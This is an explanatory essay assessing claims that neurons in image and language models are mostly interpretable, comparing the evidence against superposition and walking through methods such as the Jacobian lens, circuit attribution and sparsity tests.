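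Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes it as an Anthropic-backed startup. During the acquisition talks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire benefits if people believe that large models are readable, so outside checks matter more than usual. Such checks are possible because the language model behind his main figures is public.

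### The cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that the two share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. If so, the neuron responds to a single feature, and researchers were wrong to describe it by naming objects.

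*Feature Visualization* gave an early hint of this in 2017. Its appendix described a late layer of InceptionV1 in which many neurons reacted to several concepts, though these were usually visually similar. One example from that layer is ice cream and bread. But the appendix also described neurons in the layer before it that react to several unrelated concepts.

A shared shape is easy to find after the fact, since almost any two objects have some outline in common. The V-shape explanation is more convincing if it predicts how the neuron responds to new images. The neuron should fire for a V that belongs to neither a cat nor a car, but not for cats and cars seen from an angle that hides the V.

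The other famous example was a circuit in InceptionV1. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah traced a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of neurons that detect dogs. They and four colleagues presented this as superposition in *Zoom In* (2020). They believed the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

For example, suppose that a dog makes only one of five dog neurons fire at 1, while a car makes all five fire at 0.4. An activation of 0.4 in any one of these neurons could mean either a car or a faint dog. But a neuron in the next layer could add up the five activations and subtract 1.5. A car would give 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and a dog would give 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The later neuron would be a car detector, even though no neuron in the previous layer was.

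Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination". Without a later neuron that recovers the car, the dog neurons aren't storing it for later use, and he attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition. This was the only circuit of its kind that he and Olah showed or that he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

That is a good reason to stop citing this circuit as evidence for superposition. It is weaker evidence about other cases, but researchers should ask of those too whether later layers compute what the researchers compute from the neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three neurons in a Pythia model, the total identified "social security" almost perfectly. This showed that the three neurons together carry the information, but not that a later layer of the model computes the total.

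### Retraining InceptionV1

Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, which gave them another reason to stop reading networks neuron by neuron. Cammarata now blames problems in the network's architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow. He also says the weak tools of the time made the neurons look even less coherent than they were.

He retrained the network with the kind of architectural improvements that researchers have since introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and the training data the same. He then found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, they should have remained, because he added no neurons.

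He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If crowding forces unrelated features together, neurons in the smallest networks should combine the strangest mixtures of features. Cammarata reports that those neurons instead covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

This is the strongest evidence in the essay, but an image classifier is an easy case. The original InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and has 1,024 neurons in its last layer, or about one per class. That supports Cammarata's view that the original mixtures didn't come from a shortage of neurons. But a language model has to handle far more names, phrases and facts than it has neurons, and we can't infer from the InceptionV1 result what happens then. Cammarata's smallest networks come closer to that situation.

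Earlier studies also fit poorly with the idea that newer designs are easier to interpret. Crowd workers in Zimmermann and colleagues' study understood the units of recent image models no better than those of InceptionV1. That result is an average over the units sampled from each model, so it could miss an improvement that affects only the last layer. Bau and colleagues found far fewer detectors in a network when they added batch normalization, a standard way to help deep networks learn. The neuron that fires for lipstick and wild boars is near the end of ResNet-50, a newer design than InceptionV1. Some improvements may make neurons clearer and others may make them less clear, so it would help to test Cammarata's changes one at a time.

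### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then extends to related patterns as training continues, and each of those can lead to others. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and from there to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily conclude that "iy" and "do it yourself" are unrelated.

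The idea first appeared in a subsection of the 2021 CLIP paper that Cammarata co-wrote, which described the Spider-Man neuron. He hadn't watched neurons develop during training then, but he has since, and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, which still produces messy late layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They too were starting to respond to things related to what they already detected.

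Superposition would also allow "diy" and "do it yourself" to share a neuron, because they never end at the same token and so don't interfere, but it would allow "diy" and "Tuesday" just as easily. Recursive generalization predicts that each new trigger will be close to something the neuron already detects. Triggers should therefore appear in a sensible order, and two distant triggers should be connected by a link that the neuron learned during training.

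The toy models of superposition can't show whether the things that share a neuron are really unrelated, because none of the models' features were related in meaning. Separate input paths, like those that Dreyer and colleagues found for lipsticks and boars, don't show it either. "Diy" and "do it yourself" mean the same thing, but they probably have separate paths too, since they consist of different tokens.

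Some neurons are much harder to explain as the result of growth. One Pythia neuron fires for both "prime factors" and a fragment of certain German words, and another fires for both HTTP requests and Korean text. A series of small steps might connect such triggers, but enough steps can connect almost anything. Growth explains such a neuron only if the neuron went through those steps during training.

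### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The unit of the count is a pole, meaning either the positive or the negative activations of one neuron. He and his colleagues estimate the following:

- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- about 2–4% are not yet understood.

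He says that models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, give similar results. The remaining 2–4% is still roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles in Qwen3-32B, which has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles.

These figures differ greatly from those of 2023. In Cammarata's OpenAI project, which used GPT-4 to label neurons, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure, and the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model scored 0 out of 14. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models, but the standard has also changed. Bricken and colleagues' rater wanted one specific description that fitted the whole range of activations, whereas a pole in the new audit can have offshoots and still count as having one main job.

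The audit's result also depends on counting poles instead of neurons. If a neuron activates positively on ships and negatively on French verbs, the audit would count two clean poles, even though the neuron responds to two unrelated things. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then about 81% of neurons have one main job on each side, and many of those have two jobs in all, so "90% of poles" shouldn't be shortened to "90% of neurons". Separating the poles is still reasonable, because the sign of the activation determines which way the neuron pushes the residual stream.

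The largest source of uncertainty is how weak an activation researchers choose to count. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also fires weakly for stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly for MAGA hats and people connected to him. Suppose the *Titanic* neuron reaches 10 on the ship itself, 4 on other voyages and 2 on steam engines. With a cutoff at half of the maximum, it counts as responding to one thing, but with a cutoff at a tenth, it counts as responding to three. In Cammarata's experience, lowering the cutoff mostly adds related things and rarely makes a clear neuron hard to interpret.

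The earlier article *Curve Detectors* interpreted weak activations this way. It argued that the edges and angles that weakly activate InceptionV1's curve neurons are a natural extension of how the network detects curves, and that any secondary function would have to be rare.

Researchers also have to choose how to set the cutoff. Many use percentiles, for example the top 1% of all tokens for each neuron. If a neuron fires on one token in ten, this selects only its strongest activations. But if it fires on one token in 10,000, it was practically silent on 99% of the selected tokens, and it will look like a meaningless mixture. Cammarata therefore prefers to set the cutoff according to each neuron's own range and is wary of applying one standard to all of them. This is sensible for describing a single neuron, but it makes a percentage calculated across many neurons depend heavily on the researcher's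 judgement.

Automated tools can also make a neuron look like a mixture of unrelated things when it isn't. One tool described the *Titanic* neuron as responding to several unrelated things, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it used only the text before each token. When Cammarata looked at such cases in depth, he almost always found an explanation of this kind. In the sets he examined most closely, he judged about 97% of neurons not to be arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, though he notes that the samples were small.

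He advises against relying on the exact numbers, which he says he included because early readers felt lost without them. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, also write that whether a neuron is called monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept, though they accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

### Objections to the essay

Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind saw no reason to change his views much. MIT Technology Review reported both reactions, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes its report.

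Some of the argument can fairly be called a hunch. Cammarata calls the essay informal and presents it as a working hypothesis, and the audits of language models are preliminary. The work on InceptionV1 is more than a hunch, because he trained new networks for it and published one for others to browse.

Potts's other complaint would matter even if every neuron were readable, because a model may use too many of them at once for anyone to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured this in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. On each token, they kept the most active neurons and set the others to zero, then found how many neurons a model needs to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%, a limit taken from Goodfire's November paper.

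In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number needed also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models tested, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

Despite the title, this doesn't contradict Cammarata's main claim, because a neuron can have one clear job even if the model uses 286,000 neurons to process a word. But it does suggest that readable neurons won't be enough to make a large model's computations easy to follow.

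inneratom-ai also studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, or experts. An expert's neurons seem unusually selective if researchers measure them only on the tokens that the router sends there. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. This can't explain the audit of Qwen3-32B, which has no router, but it is a reason to be cautious about the similar results that Cammarata reports for mixture-of-experts models. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% figure itself with a separate labelling study.

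The results may also depend on which texts Goodfire used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. It suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This is a serious objection to using the descriptions for safety, because a neuron might have a rare second role that appears only on inputs like these. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the things sharing a neuron are usually related, because that claim is about ordinary text.

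Not all of the outside responses were critical. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has over a hundred times as many neurons as its stream has numbers. In addition, Linsefors points out that a Goodfire method for breaking up a model's weights found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

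These arguments make it less likely that neurons have to store far more features than they have room for. They don't show that the things that share a neuron are related, since unrelated features can also end up together by chance. The last argument relies on Goodfire's own research, so it isn't fully independent.

### Evidence that the mixtures are not random

If networks group features arbitrarily, two separately trained models should rarely combine the same ones. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for shared combinations in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. They studied pairs of sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons. They measured how much two features overlapped by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. They measured how close the features were in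 meaning by having a language model describe each one and comparing the descriptions numerically.

They selected 459,229 pairs that overlapped by more than 0.4, had a similarity in meaning below 0.2, and had a counterpart in the other model. One of the odd combinations they found in more than two models links places with data types in programming languages.

Gong and colleagues then asked two larger language models whether each pair had a less obvious connection, such as a common theme or cause and effect. At least one model found a plausible link for only 27.7% of the pairs. In a stricter test, they showed GPT-5-mini 3,800 overlapping pairs, each next to a pair that was equally dissimilar in meaning but overlapped much less, and asked which pair was more closely related. GPT-5-mini picked the overlapping pair 64.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That is about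 the score it would get if it recognized a real link in 29% of the cases and guessed in the rest.

Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition is not random, which supports Cammarata's view that the groupings contain information. Their results give much less support to his claim that the groupings are easy to understand, because the annotating models identified no connection in most cases. But Gong and colleagues excluded pairs with obviously similar meanings, so 27.7% is not the share of all overlapping features that have something in common.

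The researchers suspect that some of the unexplained links are real but hard to put into words. In one pair, a feature for Beethoven overlaps with one for frustration or suffering. Neither annotating model identified a connection, but the researchers point out that Beethoven went deaf late in life. That may be the reason, but an imaginative reader could invent a similar story for many random pairs.

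The recurring pairs are also compatible with superposition. In the toy models, which features overlapped depended partly on which ones occurred together in the data. GPT-2 and Pythia both learned from large collections of mostly English text, so they could have developed some of the same overlaps for this reason alone. Other pairs may match by chance, since a dictionary with 32,768 features contains about 537 million pairs. Cammarata's description of superposition as almost arbitrary is therefore too strong, and evidence that the groupings aren't arbitrary doesn't refute superposition.

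Gong and colleagues also examined single neurons by counting how many groups of related features each one was strongly connected to. Over a third of the strongly connected neurons were linked to only one or two groups, but a few were linked to more than 500. The models they studied are far smaller than Qwen3-32B, and a connection to a feature isn't the same as a job, so these numbers can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%. But they suggest that neurons in the same model can differ widely in how many groups they connect to, which a single average would hide.

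Ait Hou and Hwa's work on words with several meanings offers clearer evidence that some mixtures come from shared word forms. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron, the two inputs shared a word form and did not involve truly different concepts. Word form had the most influence in early layers. Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much more it contributed than meaning, and in GPT-2 this measure fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth.

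Sparse autoencoders didn't remove this kind of mixing. Between 18% and 36% of the features active on these words combined both meanings. If the network is representing the word itself, an autoencoder has nothing to separate. This fits well with a neuron that starts out responding to the letters "iy". However, Ait Hou and Hwa tested only words with more than one meaning and did not follow neurons during training.

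### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The two explanations differ most clearly about how a neuron acquires a second trigger. To test them, researchers could choose neurons at random, so that memorable examples don't dominate, and record what activates each one at regular intervals during training. Whenever a neuron began to respond to something new, a judge would compare the new trigger with two older ones, one from the same neuron and one from another neuron in the same layer. The judge would say which older trigger was more closely related to the new one, without knowing which neuron each came from.

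The two older triggers should be about equally common and should occur with the new one about equally often, because superposition also depends on frequency and co-occurrence. If recursive generalization is right, the judge should choose the neuron's own older trigger much more than half the time. If features share neurons only because they don't interfere, the judge should choose it about half the time. If features share a neuron by chance, both of its triggers should be present almost from the start, with neither developing from the other.

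The Pythia models would be a good place to start, because EleutherAI, which trained them, published 154 snapshots of each model from different points in training. Researchers could use these to trace how the neurons for "social security" and "prime factors" came to respond to so many other phrases.

A stronger test would be to train two copies of a small language model from the same random starting weights, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with every "diy" removed. If a neuron that responds to "iy" can only come to respond to "do it yourself" by way of "diy", then "iy" and "do it yourself" should share a neuron much less often in the second copy. If they share one merely because they don't interfere with each other, removing "diy" should make little difference. Researchers would need to test many such chains from several random starts, because even a small change to the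 training text can alter what an individual neuron responds to.

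## Judging a neuron by what it does to the output

Most of the argument over Cammarata's essay is about what makes neurons fire. We can also judge a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream and how later parts of the model use it. If a neuron makes the same useful contribution in response to two triggers that look unrelated, it still has a clear function. Tigges and colleagues take this view, studying neurons mainly by their computational functions and treating similarity between the triggering texts as secondary.

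Researchers can read a neuron's output vector w directly from the weights instead of inferring it from examples. The vector's individual coordinates have no obvious meaning, so researchers usually translate the whole vector into words.

### Translating a vector into words

The simplest translation is the logit lens. At the end of a transformer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix W_U to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same two steps to the residual stream h of an earlier layer:

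logit lens(h) = W_U norm(h)

These are the scores the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* applies the lens to a 34-layer Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At first the lens lists filler such as "been" and "not". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The model may have represented the spider earlier, in a form that W_U can't decode. The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, which is less plausible the further a layer is from the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The J-lens estimates what the later layers do to a vector on average, and applies that before W_U.

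To fit the lens for layer ℓ, they run the model on a text and pick a token position t. They calculate how a tiny change in each coordinate of the residual stream there would affect each coordinate of the final residual stream, at the same position and at later ones. These rates of change form a square matrix, the Jacobian. They average it over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over prompts and positions with t′ ≥ t

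J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. On a single prompt, the Jacobian would mix the model's general tendency to output a word with whatever the model was doing with that word there. Averaging over prompts keeps mainly the general tendency. Because later positions count too, the lens can also detect words that the model is not about to output. On the spider prompt, it shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layers 22 to 24.

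Researchers can test the lens by changing what it reads. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. *J-Space* reports that replacing France with China changed answers about capitals, languages and continents, but that across all such tests, an ordinary swap gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101.

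To interpret a neuron, researchers apply the lens to w instead of h. Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, W_U uses only the first to score "John", and a neuron's output vector w is (0, −2). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "John" a score of 0. But if the later layers typically add half of the second coordinate to the first, J_ℓ turns the vector into (−1, −2), and the score is −1. The logit lens misses this effect because it happens through the later layers.

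The J-lens is unreliable in roughly the first third of a model, where its word lists are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates – October 2026*, trace some of the noise to token positions with erratic gradients, which distort the average. Their revised version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and learns how much weight to give each cluster, mostly discarding the bad ones. It also filters out spurious words. A strange word in an ordinary J-lens list may therefore come from the lens rather than the neuron. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers fitted J-lenses for 36 open models, so anyone can check such lists on those models.

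### How a neuron adds "John" by subtracting

Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B's chat version, which adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author, does so through negative activations. Its activation is SiLU(g·x), which acts as a gate, times u·x. Suppose that the J-lens gives w a score of −1 for "John", as in the example above. The neuron then changes the score for "John" by −1 times its activation:

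| g·x | u·x | Gate | Activation | Change in the score for "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | open | −5.7 | +5.7 |
| 3 | 2 | open | 5.7 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | nearly closed | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | nearly closed | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Shone and Dunlap report that this neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the first row describes what happens on both prompts. The case in the second row doesn't occur for this neuron, so its positive activations are weak and come from a nearly closed gate.

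Since w is fixed, the neuron can only add more or less of the same vector, whether the text is about the password cracker or the Gospel. Any information about which John the text means has to come from other parts of the model. The neuron is polysemantic if we look at its inputs, since two unrelated topics trigger it, but its effect on the output is simply to promote the name.

Many other neurons take both signs when their gate is open, so they have two working poles. Each pole promotes the words that the other suppresses, so the top and bottom of a single list of scores for w cover both. The words at the two ends needn't be opposites in meaning.

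The *Neuron Persona Library*, a project website from 2026, records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" twice for each of its 442,368 neurons, once with the neuron's output vector added to the residual stream and once with it subtracted. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. When the vector of one neuron in layer 7 was added, the model said it was a smallpox virus.

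That doesn't make the neuron a smallpox neuron. The project scaled each vector to as much as 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream, whereas a neuron is normally one of thousands of contributors to it. At this strength, merely processing the prompts in different batches changed about a third of the replies, although 536 of 580 clear personas did reappear. The project also used a single prompt. It shows what a vector can do when it outweighs nearly everything else, which may be quite different from what the neuron does in ordinary use.

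### How often one contribution contains two concepts

If neurons mixed unrelated features in their outputs, many of them would push towards two unrelated concepts in a single step, and later layers would have to determine which one applied. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret output vectors and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

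This is good evidence that a neuron's contribution usually concerns a single concept, but it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic. A neuron could respond to fifty unrelated things and still pass if it added the same concept each time. It could also pass if it added "John" when its activation was negative and "enzyme" when it was positive, since it never does both at once. Someone who wants to know when a neuron will fire, for example to monitor a model for dangerous requests, still has to account for all its unrelated triggers.

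A list of words can also miss part of what a neuron does. Each J-lens direction belongs to a single token in the model's vocabulary, but Gurnee and colleagues, who built the lens, note that many important concepts take several tokens. Other information, such as whether the current token is inside a quotation, may have no natural word. Suppose that w has a length of 5, with a component of length 3 in the direction of "John" and a perpendicular component of length 4 that controls where a later attention block attends. The lens would list "John", and the neuron could appear to have only that function, even though the other component accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the vector's squared length.

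The lens seems to miss much of what is in the residual stream, though it is unclear how much it misses in real neurons. *J-Space* reports that about 25 J-lens directions are active at a time in the middle layers, and that together they explain at most about 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random directions would explain. This small part has a large effect on multi-step reasoning, but most of what the stream contains doesn't show up as a short list of words. It is therefore safest to read the 1% figure as applying to concepts that the model could put into words.

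### Tracing a neuron's effect through later layers

A word list describes what a vector does on average. To find out whether the vector contributed to a particular answer, researchers must trace its effect through the rest of the model on an actual prompt. Arora and colleagues developed a way to do this for neurons and used it in the study of subject-verb agreement that compared neuron activations with the MLP block's output.

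They started with pairs of sentences that differ in the number of the subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Some had a distracting noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The measure of behaviour, m, is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. For each neuron v, they calculated

attribution = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where x is the original sentence and x′ is the changed one. The first factor is how much the neuron's activation depends on the subject's number. The second is how much the choice of verb depends on the neuron. If the activation is 3 higher after "The parents" and each unit adds 0.2 to m, the neuron gets a score of 0.6.

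The slope ∂m/∂v is hard to estimate in a deep model because nonlinearities make it change from point to point. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which calculates the slope in a simplified version of the model. It freezes the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and part of each gate at the values they had on the prompt. RelP also halves the credit at every multiplication in a gated neuron, because giving both factors full credit would count the product twice. For example, if the factors are 2.86 and −2, the activation is −5.7, but full credit for each would total −11.4.

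The simplified model is only for choosing neurons. To test the choice, Arora and colleagues went back to the original model and replaced activations with their averages. They used two measures for a circuit C:

faithfulness = (m with only C intact − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only C replaced − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

where m₀ is the value when all the activations are replaced. Suppose that the full model prefers the correct verb by 4 points and that m₀ is 0. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If replacing the circuit leaves a preference of 0.2, its completeness is 0.05. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because a high value would mean that neurons outside the circuit could do the job without it.

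On 40 held-out pairs for each type of sentence, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to ideal on both measures. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features did no better at the same size. With an older attribution method, integrated gradients, the neuron circuits had been somewhat larger than the feature circuits, so part of the features' apparent advantage came from how researchers selected the neurons. The feature circuits could also include an error term, which neuron circuits don't need.

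The 200 neurons in the circuit only have to supply the difference between singular and plural, in sentences that follow four templates. The neurons outside the circuit keep their average activations, which still carry whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. Even for this narrow task, when Arora and colleagues also removed links between neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 links for faithfulness to stay above 80%.

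They then repeated the experiment about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this time with neurons from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B instead of a transcoder's features. By tracing, they found 257 neurons with high attribution. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

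By changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23, Arora and colleagues could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 questions about state capitals. The neuron's automated description concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The result is notable because Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL whose swap changed an answer as expected, though this neuron was selected because tracing had already ranked it highly. The descriptions of other neurons were less helpful. One of the "say Austin" neurons is described as relating to words ending in "un", which doesn't reveal its role in naming a city.

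Picking 23 neurons by hand also leaves out 234 that the tracing marked as important. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their results show that a circuit made of neurons can be as small as one made of learned features, but a circuit that small can still be hard to read.

### How sparse neurons are in a larger model

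In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues applied similar ideas to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They listed three ways neurons could have turned out to be a bad unit of analysis. Neurons might rarely have identifiable computational roles, they might respond strongly to inputs too varied for any short description to cover, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict the neurons' activity.

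The researchers first tested how many neurons the model needs at a time. On each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen in each layer, and set the other 92.2% to zero (inneratom-ai). The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

The model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting it, inneratom-ai calculate that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When they ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same 2.9%. The model is sparse by either count, but both shares exceed the headline 7.8%. They have not yet checked how much of the neurons' selectivity in this model comes from the router. They warn that it may not resemble the two models they did check, because its choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing.

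A 2.9% rise in loss may also matter more than it seems. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of them fairly easy, so it can hide serious damage to a less common ability, and Gao and colleagues showed, through their comparison with training compute, how much a small difference in loss can matter. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which fits the last row of the table above, where both factors are negative and the result is usually small. So some activations that look negligible by strength seem to matter for reasoning.

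Weak activations can also be important together when none is important alone. If 3,776 neurons each push an answer by 0.001 in the same direction, they contribute almost 3.8 in total. Usually they push in different directions and mostly cancel out, which may be why removing them does little harm to the model. But a small average effect from removing them doesn't show that they cancel on every input.

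### Comparing neurons with random directions

Any such comparison needs a baseline, because arbitrary directions might look sparse or meaningful too. If we rotated a layer's activations at random, the new coordinates would roughly follow a normal distribution, and the largest 7.8% of them would contain only about 38% of the vector's squared length. If neurons are much sparser than that, keeping the same number of the strongest ones preserves far more of the squared length. Squared length doesn't measure the effect on the output, so a full comparison would also require removing the weakest rotated coordinates and measuring the loss.

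Tigges and colleagues analyze what neurons compute, using random directions as baselines. For a given strong activation, they trace a subcircuit, which is the set of connections from the earlier neurons that drove the activation and to the later neurons that used it. They then sort a neuron's subcircuits into clusters, or modes. A neuron with one mode receives and passes on information in much the same way whenever it fires strongly. Some neurons have more than one mode, such as a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

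They report that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the overwhelming share of the neuron's causal effect. The baseline of random directions matters because the clustering program might find few modes in anything. A random direction mixes many neurons, so it should inherit their different connections and have more modes, or less distinct ones. If random directions had equally few, the small number would reflect the clustering rather than the neurons. Comparing computation is also more informative than comparing top examples, which can look coherent even for random directions.

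Even with that baseline, having one mode isn't the same as having one meaning. A cluster can contain different topics if the model handles them through similar connections, and one topic can be split between clusters if it reaches the neuron by different routes. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that researchers have used the same word for several criteria, including firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another, as the "John" neuron does, so it would be misleading to count that neuron simply as a success or a failure.

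### What the 95% and 73% figures measure

To test whether neurons are predictable, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

This is an easy comparison. If Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron were described only as "ships", a judge could still separate *Titanic* passages from random ones almost perfectly, because hardly any random passage mentions a ship. The judge would fail on passages about fishing boats, where the description predicts activity that may not occur. A test on phrases chosen to fit the description, like the one Huang and colleagues ran on GPT-4's labels, would show much more about how precise the new descriptions are.

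Accuracy on a balanced test can also overstate how useful a description would be for monitoring. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In a million passages, the judge would correctly identify 950 of the 1,000 in which the neuron fires but also raise about 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be correct.

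The second test is harder. A model read the description and simulated the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers checked how well the simulated activations could stand in for the real ones. We can write the score as

damage repaired by the simulation / most damage that could be repaired

Suppose that removing a neuron raises the loss on some passages by 0.10, and that at most 0.08 of this could be repaired. If the simulated activations repair 0.058, the score is about 73%, the figure that Tigges and colleagues report, although the simulation repairs only 58% of the total damage in this example. A simulation that does no better than removing the neuron scores zero. Unlike the correlation that Bills and colleagues used, this score gives the most weight to mistakes that affect the model's predictions, so it better tests whether a description captures what the neuron does for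 the model.

The 73% applies to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues say that a neuron exerts most of its influence above the 97th percentile of its activations or below the 3rd, which together make up about 6% of tokens. This figure isn't comparable to the 7.8% of activations that the model needs, because the percentiles compare one neuron's activations across tokens, while the sparsity test compares many neurons on one token. A neuron that usually has an activation of 4 may be kept on an ordinary token, while another at its maximum of 1 is set to zero. The small loss in the sparsity test therefore doesn't show that the descriptions cover the activations the model relies on.

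In a third test, the researchers used the descriptions to write new text, and some of it made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is convincing evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons. Like feature visualization, though, the test is less informative about the limits of a neuron's role. For example, text full of references to Colorado may make a neuron fire more strongly than anything in the collection without showing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

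### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

A description that explains a neuron should also help people find neurons for practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this in open-weight models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens word lists. The neurons needed no further training or labelled examples.

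The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. We would expect roughly this if neurons track useful concepts that don't match the categories people care about. A classifier can learn exactly where its examples place the boundary of "harmful", whereas training sets a neuron's boundary wherever it helps the model predict text. Like sparse autoencoders, neurons have the greatest advantage when nobody has collected labelled examples yet, such as when a new kind of harm appears.

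Steering went better. Shone and Dunlap added the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream, which changed the model's behaviour about as well as vectors from trained methods did. They describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. Adding the vector by hand bypasses that switch, so successful steering shows that the vector has the intended effect, but not that the neuron normally adds the vector in the right contexts.

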